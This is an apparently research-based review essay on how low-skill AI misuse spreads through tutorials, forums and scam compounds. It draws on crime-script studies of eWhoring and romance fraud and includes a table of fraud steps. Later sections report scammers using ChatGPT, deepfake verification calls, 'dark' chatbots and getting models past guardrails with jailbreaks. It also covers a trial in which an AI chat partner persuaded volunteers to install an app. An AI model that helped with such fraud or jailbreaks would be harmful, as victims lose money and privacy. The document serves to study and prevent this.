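# How low-skill AI misuse spreads through tutorials, influencers and paid instruction

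## Low-skill AI misuse, and how people learned fraud before AI

Low-skill AI misuse is harmful use of artificial intelligence that requires only the ability to follow instructions and use ready-made tools. Much of it is ordinary fraud carried out with AI. In the grandparent frauds that Maras describes in *AI crime*, an older person gets a call from what sounds like a distressed grandchild who needs money at once because of an accident or an arrest. Other offenders have used deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a person doing or saying what they did not) to pose as homeowners and sell property they do not own. Some of the misuse involves no money. Schools have reported students who used "nudify" apps on photographs of classmates, mostly girls, and shared the fake nudes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose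 AI.

People can learn to misuse AI from how-to videos, chat channels, paid classes and influencers who display the income they say they have made. Well before generative AI, members of online forums were already giving beginners instructions for fraud and hacking, and a market had developed that rented out the more difficult parts.

### Where low-skill misuse begins and ends

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI tools to "facilitate, augment or execute actions that may cause downstream harm", and they also count attacks on the AI systems themselves. The team, from Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved easily accessible features and minimal technical expertise. Attacks on the models came mainly from researchers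 demonstrating a weakness. The sample is old, and journalists notice vivid fakes more readily than quiet technical operations, so it probably overstates the low-skill share.

"Low-skill" describes what the user has to do, though the tool may be extremely sophisticated. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, distinguish harm that requires specialist adaptation of a model from harm that a public model allows "out of the box". Some abusers retrain open image models to make sexual material, which takes effort and know-how. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, could have it make sexualised pictures of real people with very few restrictions. The harm is similar in both cases, but only the Grok users' misuse was low-skill.

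Expert hacking falls outside the definition of low-skill misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which an intruder automated 80 to 90% of the effort of a break-in and kept people for the critical decisions. Someone still had to know which decisions were critical. Some hacking now takes little skill, though, because underground marketplaces sell pre-packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). A buyer who runs such a package by following the seller's directions falls inside the definition.

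Many workers in industrial scam centres also lack technical skill, but the organisation supplies the scripts, the software and a team to take the money, so each worker needs to know only one step. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an online relationship and then steers the target into a fake investment. Workers described a clear hierarchy and debts to the company for the cost of bringing them to Cambodia. One made video calls from a particular laptop that had face-swapping software. Another handed each account to a different team once the relationship felt stable, and never learned how that team took the money. Someone working alone has to put all of these steps together, and a tutorial teaches them how.

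Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute use a similar division in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They test AI models in scenarios involving lone offenders with limited technical skills, lone offenders who can program, and organised groups with specialised roles. Low-skill misuse mostly comes from non-technical people acting alone, though groups of friends and loose online crews do it too.

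### Instructors, tool suppliers, learners and victims

A *method* is a repeatable recipe for making money or committing fraud that someone teaches, trades or sells. An *instructor* teaches a method, free or for payment, and a *learner* takes it up. The *tool supplier* provides the software or service that the method relies on, and may be a criminal who rents out attacks or an ordinary company whose image generator suits the method. The *victim* loses money, privacy or reputation.

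One person can hold several of these positions. A learner who pays for a worthless course is the instructor's victim, but may then use whatever it did teach to defraud others. Learners can also become instructors. Many people watch a video about a scam and never commit one, so the size of an instructor's audience is, by itself, a poor guide to how much crime follows.

### From skilled hackers to rented services

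In the 1980s and early 1990s, a very small number of fairly skilled people carried out online crime. According to Hughes and colleagues, they met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to break into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. The early web then brought in a rush of beginners who ran programs other people had written, with little idea of how they worked. Established members called them "skids", short for "script kiddies". Newcomers could serve a kind of apprenticeship, borrowing tools at first and gaining standing by slowly learning to make their own.

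Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, describe the resulting community as a set of rings. A very small core finds flaws in computer systems and works out how to exploit them. A slightly larger group packages those discoveries as tools and sells them. A large group of skids uses the tools, and still larger groups at the edges "aren't really technical at all" but buy services, run scams, do graphic design and resell other people's products. People often entered through play, a process criminologists call "digital drift", in which a young person moves from online video games to minor, less technical offences at the fringe of a hacker community, and sometimes on to serious ones.

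The tools were hard to use, so customers needed help setting them up, and a second market grew to provide it. Sellers then found it more profitable to keep the tools, run them themselves and sell the results. This is *cybercrime-as-a-service*, the renting out of criminal tools and support to buyers who need little skill. A typical product is the "booter", a site whose customers can flood a website or an opponent's connection with traffic until it drops offline, without understanding how the attack works. Musotto and Wall (2020), in *More Amazon than Mafia*, analysed the operations and payments of one booter and found a business model much like that of legitimate online retail.

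*Crime is boring*, a 2020 workshop version of Collier's study, places this change in the preceding two decades. By the 2010s, then, most people in this economy needed little technical skill. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the same research on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, goes further and describes a skill barrier that falls "to near zero".

*Entanglement* (2022), a study of an internet marketing forum and its links to cybercrime, cites two earlier counts that found only a limited number of specialised service listings on underground forums. One explanation is that offenders find it difficult to outsource the critical parts of a crime. Another is that much of the work requires computing skill but not secrecy, so criminals can hire for it on the open market. If the first explanation is right, beginners in the 2010s still had to learn the parts of a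 crime they couldn't buy, which left plenty of room for instructors.

Fraud had never depended on code. Romance fraud, which costs people in the UK £106 million a year by figures that Mai and colleagues cite, requires patience and a believable story. A beginner lacked the words, the photographs, a way to reach targets and a way to collect the money. Underground communities circulated much of this ready-made, as fraud scripts, website templates and "packs" of pictures and prepared messages for people who posed as someone else in sexual chats. Newcomers valued the company of other members as much as the knowledge, according to Hughes and colleagues, and a chatbot can supply that company less easily than it can supply the words.

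### Hustle culture

Much similar teaching went on openly, as advice on earning side income. *Hustle culture* is online content that presents quick side income as available to anyone who copies a formula. According to *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business-planning tool at a small-business centre, the positive story treats such work as a path to autonomy and self-realisation. Researchers have warned that this story hides how precarious many of the ventures are, and that people often start them because they lack other choices. Would-be entrepreneurs also need what scholars call a "hidden curriculum" of small digital skills, such as converting files and managing passwords, before AI tools are of any use to them. People do want step-by-step instruction, mostly for innocent reasons.

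Sliding into deception rarely requires a decision to become a criminal. Someone who sells chatbot-written e-books, or fills websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, makes very little per item, and the schemes that Hughes and colleagues saw on underground forums often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. The obvious way to earn more is to add pages, accounts and invented people to run them. At some point the buyer or advertiser is paying for something that is not what it appears to be, and the person running the scheme may not have noticed the change because the tasks look the same. *Entanglement* describes a "blurry frontier" between legal and criminal computer work, where a contractor can build a site or a tool without knowing what the client wants it for.

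An offer to teach people how to make money can itself be a fraud. *Beyond Metadata* (2025) describes a system that checks videos against YouTube's policies. It classed as a scam a generic video called "How to earn money online", whose description promised fast money and passive income. Neither the title nor the description taught a crime, but the system flagged the video for using a promise of easy money to draw viewers off the site. US regulators deal with costlier versions of the same thing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer fraud, brought 40 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, and its targets included business-opportunity and money-making schemes, according to the law firm Orrick in *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026).

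### What researchers can see

Maras says "we don't really know" how common AI crime is. Countries have no shared definitions, categories or standard way to collect the data. The existing data are a patchwork, and each source leaves out different people.

Public forums and chat channels come closest to showing instruction as it happens. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds a collection of more than 100 million posts covering over 15 years. Such posts are a skewed sample, because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet, while people selling one have good reason to boast. Hughes and colleagues found that the forums they studied gave little direct insight into AI use in corporate and consumer fraud, which seemed to be confined to more professional operations elsewhere. When they used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding, those threads alone gave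 a wholly misleading picture, because the model returned what they had asked for and left out the more common uses that appeared in random samples.

Court files give details that forums don't, such as names, dates, payments and sometimes the lesson itself. But they cover only the people whom police identified and prosecutors charged. Those people are a small share of offenders if the Cambridge researchers are right that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the justice system.

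Only AI companies and social platforms can see what their users type or upload. But an AI company usually can't see whether a victim paid, and it sees nothing when an offender runs a downloaded model on a private computer. The companies generally keep the underlying data private. Security firms also publish case reports, but they have a commercial reason to present a small experiment as a major trend. Even the useful cases tend to lack detail, and Mai and colleagues complain that incident reports rarely specify which model the offender used or how existing defences performed.

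The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has gathered complaints since 2001 and first counted those involving AI separately in its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). More than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau said the true figures could be higher, which is likely because victims can report AI only if they notice it. In one experiment, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or about 70%. These scams are the main business of the scam compounds, so the total is a poor measure of what beginners do with tutorials.

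Many victims never complain. Americans reported a little over $12 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2024, but the agency estimates that the real cost could have been as high as $195.9 billion. People stay silent out of embarrassment and, when sexual images are involved, fear of further harm. Surveys can find some of these unreported cases. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. But a survey of victims cannot show who made the images or where they learned to do it.

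These gaps make it hard to tell whether cheap AI combined with mass instruction brings more people into fraud and abuse, makes existing offenders more productive, or mainly enriches those who teach. Complaints could rise by the same amount if thousands of newcomers each had one or two victims, or if a few hundred established fraudsters each reached ten times as many people as before. A forum full of beginners asking for lessons is consistent with either explanation, and also with most beginners earning nothing while only the people selling courses make a reliable income.

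## The steps of a fraud, as tutorials set them out

How many newcomers AI and mass instruction could bring into fraud depends on what a beginner has to do to commit fraud and how much of that a lesson can supply. Criminologists use *crime scripts*, which are step-by-step accounts of how people commit a type of crime, from preparation to exit. Tutorials have proved an unusually good source for writing these scripts.

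### Crimes as scripts

The method dates from 1994, when Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. Researchers in that field had suggested that people store what they know about everyday routines in a form something like a play. Their favourite example was a meal in a restaurant, in which the customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Each scene makes the next one possible. The script has roles and props, as well as variants called *tracks*. In the fast-food track, for instance, the customer pays before eating.

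Cornish thought that crimes, including many that look mindless, unfold in much the same way. He wanted to apply this idea to situational crime prevention, which tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. People who design these measures need to know exactly what offenders do, but they often had only partial information. Police who investigate professional car theft, for example, may study closely how thieves disguise a stolen vehicle, because that helps with detection, but collect little that would help prevent the theft. A script that covers the whole crime shows more points where someone could intervene.

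Cornish's general version, the "universal script", has nine scenes. Roughly, the offender gets ready (preparation), enters the setting (entry), sets up the conditions for the crime (pre-condition), finds a target (instrumental pre-condition), makes an approach (instrumental initiation), gains the upper hand (instrumental actualization), commits the crime (doing), deals with the immediate aftermath (post-condition) and gets away (exit).

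Researchers have built scripts from interviews, police records and court documents. Cornish gives a reason to be careful with interviews of experienced offenders. He draws on a theory of skill in which a person starts with facts ("knowing that") and turns them through practice into ability ("knowing how"). Once the ability is automatic, the facts come to mind less readily, so a practised fraudster may leave out steps without meaning to.

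A tutorial writer has to spell out the steps of a fraud, in order, for a reader who has never taken them. Forum replies are useful too, because learners post where they got stuck. The same theory also implies that a tutorial can help a learner only so far, since reading one supplies only the facts.

### A worked example: selling fake sexual encounters

"eWhoring" is the offenders' word for posing as the person in a set of sexual pictures, usually a young woman, and charging strangers for images, video or sexual chat. The victims are the buyer and the woman in the pictures, who usually has not agreed to any of it. Hutchings and Pastrana (2019), in *Understanding eWhoring*, found no prosecutions. Buyers may not realise they have been cheated, or may be too embarrassed to tell the police.

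The two researchers used the largest underground forum in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection, which had a board devoted to the subject. In late 2018 that board received around 5,000 posts a month, and it had recently attracted more first-time posters than any other board, about 100 a month. To find tutorials, the researchers searched thread titles for words such as "guide" and used a machine-learning classifier to remove threads that asked for lessons. That left 297 threads containing 6,519 posts by 2,401 members. One researcher read the text, sorted it under Cornish's nine scenes and noted the difficulties members reported at each. The researchers downloaded no pictures, because some might have shown children.

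The table gives the result in general terms, with the intervention that Hutchings and Pastrana attach to each scene.

| Scene | What the offender does | Obstacles members reported | Proposed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Learns the technique from other members | False or misleading tutorials; the best methods stay private | Spread distrust of tutorials |
| Entry | Obtains a set of images | Overused pictures that platforms or buyers recognise; malware in the files; legal danger if the person is under age | Make it likelier that platforms recognise the images |
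| Pre-condition | Invents a persona and backstory; opens accounts | Phone and bank checks; trouble editing images and video | Verify accounts and close those that people misuse |
| Instrumental pre-condition | Advertises and meets possible buyers | Deleted advertisements, closed accounts, people who never pay | Detect the advertisements |
| Instrumental initiation | Negotiates a price | Demands for free samples or proof of identity | Warn possible buyers, to reduce demand |
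| Instrumental actualization | Takes payment | Buyers who reverse the payment afterwards | Close payment accounts |
| Doing | Sends pictures or plays recorded video as if live | Unconvincing video; in some cases, conscience | Detect and block known images |
| Post-condition | Blocks the buyer or asks for more money | Discovery, which members did not much fear | Let buyers report anonymously |
| Exit | Converts the proceeds into usable money | Frozen accounts; gift cards that lose value on exchange | Regulate the exchange of gift cards and other currency substitutes |

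Learning is itself a step in this fraud. The business is not an obvious one, and Hutchings and Pastrana concluded that members had learned it on the forum rather than inventing it themselves. Besides posting free tutorials, members advertised paid e-books, answered questions and offered private tuition. The instructors had their own reasons to share, including forum reputation and the sale of images.

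Much of the work that follows is clerical, such as opening accounts, keeping a backstory consistent and posting advertisements. Hutchings and Pastrana counted 176 websites and apps that members suggested as places to find buyers, 120 of them chatrooms, though many were already overrun. Almost none of this work requires programming. The technical exception was manipulating recorded video, and tutorials on it drew long runs of complaints from people who could not make it work.

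Persuasion was harder to teach. Instructors gave advice on tone and ready-made phrases, but one held that people could learn to steer a difficult conversation but could not be taught to do it. Beginners were also often rejected, and one was ready to give up after two days without a sale. On this evidence, the tutorials gave people enough to start, but carrying on depended on practice and patience, a need that someone reading only the instructions would not see.

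The proposed interventions are drawn from the script, and the study did not test them. The offenders' complaints about automatic ad detection and requests for a phone number lend support to some of them. Others have obvious drawbacks. A shared list of known images could block a legitimate online sex worker's own pictures after someone stole them, and ad detection could flag her real advertisements. Companies may also lack a reason to act, because a dating site does not bear the buyer's loss and may benefit from having many active accounts that show attractive women.

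Members also described variations on the main script. Nine tutorials suggested blackmailing buyers, although the forum apparently banned the subject. Others covered sending malware, earning commission by steering buyers to other sites, and tricking a buyer into paying twice. The easiest variation was to take the money and send nothing, which avoids the work of obtaining and delivering images. Some members objected to this on moral grounds. Others complained that it left everyone with warier buyers, an argument that also suited people who sold images. The recommended fraud was therefore more elaborate than necessary, perhaps partly because the instructors made money from the elaborate version.

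### What recurs across frauds

eWhoring is one of the cases in a review that Leclerc and Morgenthaler, in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, wrote for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They screened nearly 2,000 records and kept 19 studies, on subjects that included phishing, stolen card data, phone scams, romance and investment fraud, and ransomware. Three elements kept coming up. Offenders communicate with the victim at some point, by phone, email or chat. They rely on *enablers*, people outside the core group who supply something it lacks, such as a programmer who writes malware or a bank employee who passes on customer details. And they use *money mules*, people whose accounts offenders use to receive and pass on stolen money, so that the trail does not lead straight back to them.

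Fraud looks like teamwork in the review, partly because of the cases chosen. The ransomware groups had around 15 members each, and an early phishing script describes the work of one criminal organisation, based on phone taps and interviews with investigators. Police tend to focus on groups of that kind. The two most recent scripts in the review begin with forming a criminal group, whereas the eWhoring script begins with reading tutorials. Someone working alone seems to get from the forum some of what a group member gets from colleagues.

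The other elements change in a similar way. A lone eWhoring seller's enablers are the people who trade sets of images. Few tutorials mention a mule, because sellers could take payment into an account under an invented name or accept gift cards. Leclerc and Morgenthaler say that, to their knowledge, script researchers had not yet studied money laundering through gift cards. So a beginner's most likely way of cashing out was one of the less understood parts of the process.

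Romance fraud has the most fully developed script. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combined 50 studies, including ten that had already proposed models of the process with anywhere from a few steps to 16. It divides the fraud into nine scenes, which do not match Cornish's. The scammer prepares, selects a target, makes contact and moves the conversation from a dating site or social network to a private channel. The scammer then grooms the victim, often for months, building affection and isolating them from friends and family. Next, the scammer asks for money and the victim pays. When the victim will not or cannot pay more, the scammer may turn to threats or to blackmail with intimate pictures. Finally, the scammer disappears or tries again, sometimes posing as someone who can recover the lost money.

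The opening scenes of a romance scam closely resemble those of eWhoring. Both use an invented persona and stolen photographs, and both move from a public platform to a private channel. The main difference is how long they take. An eWhoring sale can be over in one conversation, so a beginner quickly finds out whether the method works. A romance scammer may spend months on one person before asking for anything, and so needs more help from experienced people along the way. Some organisations provide this help as formal training or "playbooks" of prepared lines. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan treat both as optional, since scammers who work alone often do without them.

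In *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026) show what that help looks like in practice. They interviewed 15 romance fraudsters in Ghana, ten still active and five who had stopped, and read eight United States court cases with Ghanaian connections. Following an earlier simplification, they reduced Cornish's nine scenes to four phases: preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity.

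In their account, preparation is mostly social. Prospective offenders, often short of money and work, first persuade themselves that fraud is a justified way to support a family. Then they tell a brother, cousin, friend or neighbour who is already involved. They may run errands and manage inboxes for that person before getting proper instruction. One former offender recalled that his mentor made the first fake profile for him, then had him make another and show it to him. Learners went back for advice when a victim became difficult. One man called his mentor "father". Established offenders trained newcomers in turn and gave them a percentage of what they brought in.

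An apprentice has someone to check their work, which a written tutorial cannot offer and forum replies offer only in part. But the sample probably makes apprenticeship look more common than it is. The first interviewees were three leaders of fraud networks, who referred the researchers to other active offenders, many of whom they had trained. The researchers also recruited people independently to correct for this. All 15 interviewees were men with at least three years' experience, so the interviews leave out people who gave up early.

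In the eWhoring script, the offender exits by turning the proceeds into money. In the Ghanaian study, Abubakari and colleagues use "exit" to mean giving up fraud altogether, as distinct from dropping one victim, since most offenders handle several at once. Former offenders said they quit because of falling returns, the arrest of someone close to them, and religious fear or guilt. Moral changes of heart usually followed a practical setback. One man stopped when police caught a friend who had been teaching the group its tricks, which left him without a teacher and worried about his own arrest.

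### What a tutorial leaves out

Some tutorials are wrong. Members of the eWhoring forum accused one another of misleading beginners, and some copied tutorials from elsewhere, presumably to collect reputation points. Others are out of date. Members had recommended messaging services that no longer existed when Hutchings and Pastrana read the posts, and one 2012 tutorial suggested what seems to have been a digital currency provider that closed in 2013.

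A harder problem is that members may not post their lucrative methods. They warned each other that sharing a good new source of buyers could cost hundreds of dollars for a little reputation. Hutchings and Pastrana accept that such methods may be missing from their data, and that their script captures one period of a changing trade. They did not try to measure how common any practice was. The 2,401 members who posted in the tutorial threads include instructors, critics and people asking questions, and the posts cannot show how many ever made a sale.

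Real offending is also less orderly than a numbered list. Cornish stressed that offenders respond to circumstances and that a missing opportunity or accomplice can interrupt a crime at any stage. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan's script of romance fraud includes arrows back to earlier steps. A scammer who meets resistance returns to grooming, one who learns something about the victim adjusts the persona, and one who has finished with a victim may later select them again. They describe the script as a range of possible actions and have not yet checked it against real cases. Most of their 50 studies rely on victims, investigators or legal files, and none of the ten earlier models drew directly on offenders.

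Ekblom and Gill (2015) argue in *Rewriting the Script* that the concept Cornish imported from psychology was rather unclear and is too narrow for what researchers now do with it. Cognitive scientists used "script" to mean knowledge in a person's head, while Cornish wanted it to cover both offenders' own accounts and fuller versions that a researcher assembles from several sources. A tutorial differs from all of these because it records what an instructor wants a learner to believe about the crime, and the instructor may be selling images or an e-book. That is a weakness in a study of how experienced offenders work, but much less of one in a study of what beginners learn.

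### Extracting scripts automatically

Reading thousands of posts by hand is slow, and Leclerc and Morgenthaler recommend that researchers update scripts regularly as methods change. Several groups have therefore tried using language models for part of the work, mostly on victims' reports, which are plentiful and often public.

The largest of these efforts, *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), measures tactics more than sequence. Wen, Ogot and colleagues wrote 35 questions about a fraud and applied them to 10,994 victim reports, using simple look-ups for some and a language model for the rest. Eleven of the questions concern manipulation, such as whether the offender claimed official authority, set a deadline, or demanded further fees after a first payment. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as the two humans agreed with each other (Cohen's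 kappa of 0.69 and 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Each major type of fraud had its own profile of tactics. The answers can show that an offender vanished after payment, but they do not form a script, because most of the order of events still has to be worked out. Many reports also lacked details an investigator could act on, and almost none included the identifiers needed to trace cryptocurrency. A better model cannot recover what a victim never wrote down, so Wen and colleagues suggest having AI ask follow-up questions while people make their reports.

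*PreScam* (2026) comes closer to Cornish's idea. It divides each report into a first contact, rounds of engagement and an outcome, then has the model check its own result for mistakes such as events in the wrong order or a victim's action attributed to the scammer. Every round must contain at least one psychological technique, so the model merges any round without one into a neighbouring round or moves it to the beginning or end. This keeps the account tidy but may hide practical steps that involve no persuasion.

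Two other projects put scripts to practical use. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trains a model on partial conversations to judge whether they are scams, predict the scammer's next line and explain its purpose. In one example, the scammer poses as an investigator, and the expected next move is to ask whether the target sold a bank account or is a victim of identity theft. *BEACON* (2025) describes a model that labels the psychological tactic and the stage of the fraud in a victim's story. Training improved the model considerably over the original version, but it learned only from public accounts, and police complaint records would probably provide clearer timelines.

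Victims' reports and tutorials leave out almost opposite parts of a fraud. A victim can describe the approach, the conversation, the payment and what came after, but usually doesn't know how the offender learned the method, obtained the pictures, opened the accounts or cashed out. Much of the help that instruction gives offenders comes in those scenes. In a fraud like eWhoring, buyers may never discover the deception, so there may be no report to extract a script from.

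## Which steps AI makes easier, and for whom

A tutorial gives a beginner the steps of a fraud, and AI can then do parts of those steps for them. It can do things the beginner doesn't know how to do, such as write fluent Portuguese or speak in someone else's voice, so people can commit frauds they previously lacked the skills for. It can also save hours on work that anyone could do, such as by answering a hundred messages in an evening, but this mostly benefits people who already have victims to write to.

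Researchers know a fair amount about amateur offenders who talk on public forums and workers who have left scam compounds, but much less about fraudsters who follow tutorials alone and don't discuss what they do.

### From persona to cash-out

**Persona.** People who sold fake sexual encounters used to complain that buyers and platforms recognised overused pictures. Image generators remove that obstacle because a search for an invented face leads to no real person. They also make good pictures worth much less. In a 2023 thread quoted by Hughes and colleagues, a forum member said AI-made faces "exist in abundance" and guessed that if 5,000 people copied one successful AI influencer, 4,995 would fail. The member said the company behind that influencer had paid for advertising and had plenty of fake followers.

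AI helps more with the backstory. Someone who claims to be an engineer has to answer questions about engineering convincingly. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats, examines software used by scammers in Southeast Asian compounds. One translation product includes a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users can load it with knowledge of a profession, and it then suggests replies in character. Di Girolamo thinks this may let people with little education pass as specialists. He bases this on the software and interviews with scammers, which don't show how often it works.

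A persona also needs accounts, and AI helps little with getting them. Compound workers register theirs with identities the organisation has bought. Di Girolamo also describes a suite of 13 products. Several supply phone numbers, payment cards or disguised internet connections, none of which requires an AI model.

AI most obviously speeds up writing the opening message. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into clicking, paying or giving up passwords), a model can produce personalised messages "96% faster" than people can. But *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that a quickly written message still has to suit the recipient's work and avoid details that reveal it as fake. Its participants judged AI-written messages containing four levels of workplace detail, but they knew the messages were simulated, so their answers are a poor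 guide to what they would click in practice.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) comes closer to real conditions. The researchers recruited 108 older volunteers in California for a study of emails and sent each one to three phishing emails written by AI. Some clicked, but a click alone does not complete a theft. The researchers also started with willing recipients and working addresses, which a beginner has to find.

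*Reimagining Fraud Operations*, published by the security company Trend Micro under its TrendAI brand, describes a laboratory test in which a chain of commercial AI services produced a video of an invented influencer promoting an invented product, with very little human input. Trend Micro concludes that one person can now run a campaign that once took a team of specialists. But professional researchers built the chain, and the test ended with the finished video, without anyone placing the advertisement, taking an order or collecting money.

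Scam compounds now contact very large numbers of people. *US tech powers global scam industry* (Associated Press, 2026) reports on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Records he smuggled out to the news agency show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, or more than 1,600 a day. He said he chatted with over 100 people on a typical shift, so most of the 50,000 can have received little more than a greeting.

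**Conversation.** This step takes the most labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which draws on interviews with 145 insiders, reports that 87% of the staff in one Myanmar division of about 300 people handled first contact and trust-building. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts in a particular style, translate, and suggest replies based on the chat so far. In *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (Reuters, 2025), a former forced worker gave a similar account of a compound that targeted American estate agents, though Reuters could not verify every detail.

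For these workers, AI mainly replaces language skill. Di Girolamo notes that operators can now recruit people regardless of the languages they speak. A beginner at home can get the same help from an ordinary chatbot, which supplies some of the wording and fluency that were hard to teach in earlier tutorials.

None of the people interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* knew of a compound that had handed all of the trust-building to AI. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model use.

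The same team tested whether AI could do the job. Each volunteer spent a week texting two partners, one human and one AI, for at least 15 minutes a day, and believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) complied with the AI and four (18%) with the human. The volunteers also rated the AI more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

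The trial is good evidence that a language model can keep up a warm friendship for a week, although some volunteers had moments of doubt. It is weaker evidence that AI outperforms scammers. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did the chatting as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps on different pretexts. The AI was a purpose-built system with separate components for memory, timing and follow-up, which someone with only a chatbot subscription does not have.

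Few people on the forums had anything so elaborate. One member reported in 2025 that targets could recognize AI-run profiles when they asked something complicated. Others thought automated chat was making buyers warier in general, and that some former targets now went straight to chatbots for romance. A few recommended instead taking fewer customers, giving them more personal attention and charging higher prices.

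**Proof of identity.** A doubtful target may ask for a voice message, a video call, or a photograph of the person holding a written name. More than three-quarters of the 34 insiders described AI-made faces or voices as part of the work, including brief "verification" calls with swapped faces. Video was one of the harder obstacles for beginners on the eWhoring forum.

Software has lowered the barrier to impersonation but has not removed it. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller who answers doubtful buyers with a cloned voice, then a photograph, and only in rare cases a live deepfake call. The seller bought a computer first, then software as the business grew. Other members discussed using deepfakes to pass the identity checks that platforms run on new accounts. They were also clearly interested in video fraud against companies, but mostly shared news stories about it.

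**Payment.** Compound managers don't let AI ask victims for money. Insiders consistently said that a senior specialist takes over at that point, because the work requires improvising and reading the victim carefully, and a mistake would waste weeks of effort. Scammers also don't need AI to build the fake investment site, because they can buy a ready-made one. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy, with its code, cost a little over $200.

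**Cash-out.** Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI services that help people turn proceeds into usable money. The compound insiders considered laundering too critical to hand over. The lack of a market on the forums is weak evidence by itself, but a beginner's obstacle is getting an account that a bank or payment company will leave open, and better writing does not provide one.

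### What forum members did with AI

Hughes and colleagues give the broadest view of amateurs. They searched the Cambridge collection for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Some of those words are common, so many of the threads barely touch on AI. A topic model, software that groups similar texts, sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers judged 11 of them to be about AI. These topics never had more than 100 threads in a month.

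That figure is an undercount, because the model formed a topic only when it found at least ten similar threads and left the others ungrouped. When the researchers checked six boards devoted to AI on one site, the model had left 43.7% of the threads ungrouped. But even double the count would be modest for communities of this size.

Thread counts show what people discuss but not whether it works, so two researchers also read 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 from across the topics, and 2,603 from those a language model had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding. One researcher then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model had also tried to label threads in which AI helped someone overcome a barrier, but its labels were nearly always wrong, so the conclusions about novices rest on the researchers' own reading.

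#### Coding and novices

Hughes and colleagues found that "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and a model writes it, gave novices little that ready-made scripts did not already give them. If AI were going to turn beginners into hackers, the evidence should appear in discussions of vibe coding. Forum members sell ready-made scripts, or give them away once they have become less effective, and a script that already runs is more useful to a beginner than new code that needs fixing.

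People who could already program saved time, mostly on generic tasks in their day jobs or hobby projects. Many said users had to know what to ask for and how to find the AI's mistakes. When one member posted AI-written instructions for disguising malware, a more experienced member joked that if criminals worked like this, security analysts would have only an hour's work a day.

The researchers concede that people judge their own productivity badly and that those who do profit may keep quiet. But they argue that anyone with a repeatable way to raise beginners' skills could win status and customers by showing it, so some evidence of it should appear on the forums. This argument is fairly strong for anything people would want to sell or teach, but weaker for a trick that one person keeps to themselves.

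#### "Dark" chatbots

Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots that supposedly had no *guardrails*, the training and filters that make an AI model refuse harmful requests. Some sellers said they had retrained theirs on criminal material. The press and security companies gave these products a lot of attention. Most forum discussion of them consisted of requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the code did not work without expert help. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence of a novice successfully using one to learn or to build a working tool.

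The people behind one much-reported product seemed to agree when they withdrew it. They wrote that it was only an unrestricted version of an openly available model, and that anyone could get equally good results from ChatGPT with a well-known *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model past its guardrails. Two earlier studies that Hughes and colleagues review support this. Dupont and colleagues read 160 forum threads and found that people mostly tried to adapt mainstream products and rarely succeeded with custom-made ones. Lin and colleagues traced 212 custom-made services to only eight underlying systems, although the services they examined could write phishing emails and basic malicious code.

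Hughes and colleagues compare the enthusiasm for forbidden chatbots to buying hacking gear for show. Trying one and posting the results gave newcomers something to do together.

#### Guardrails

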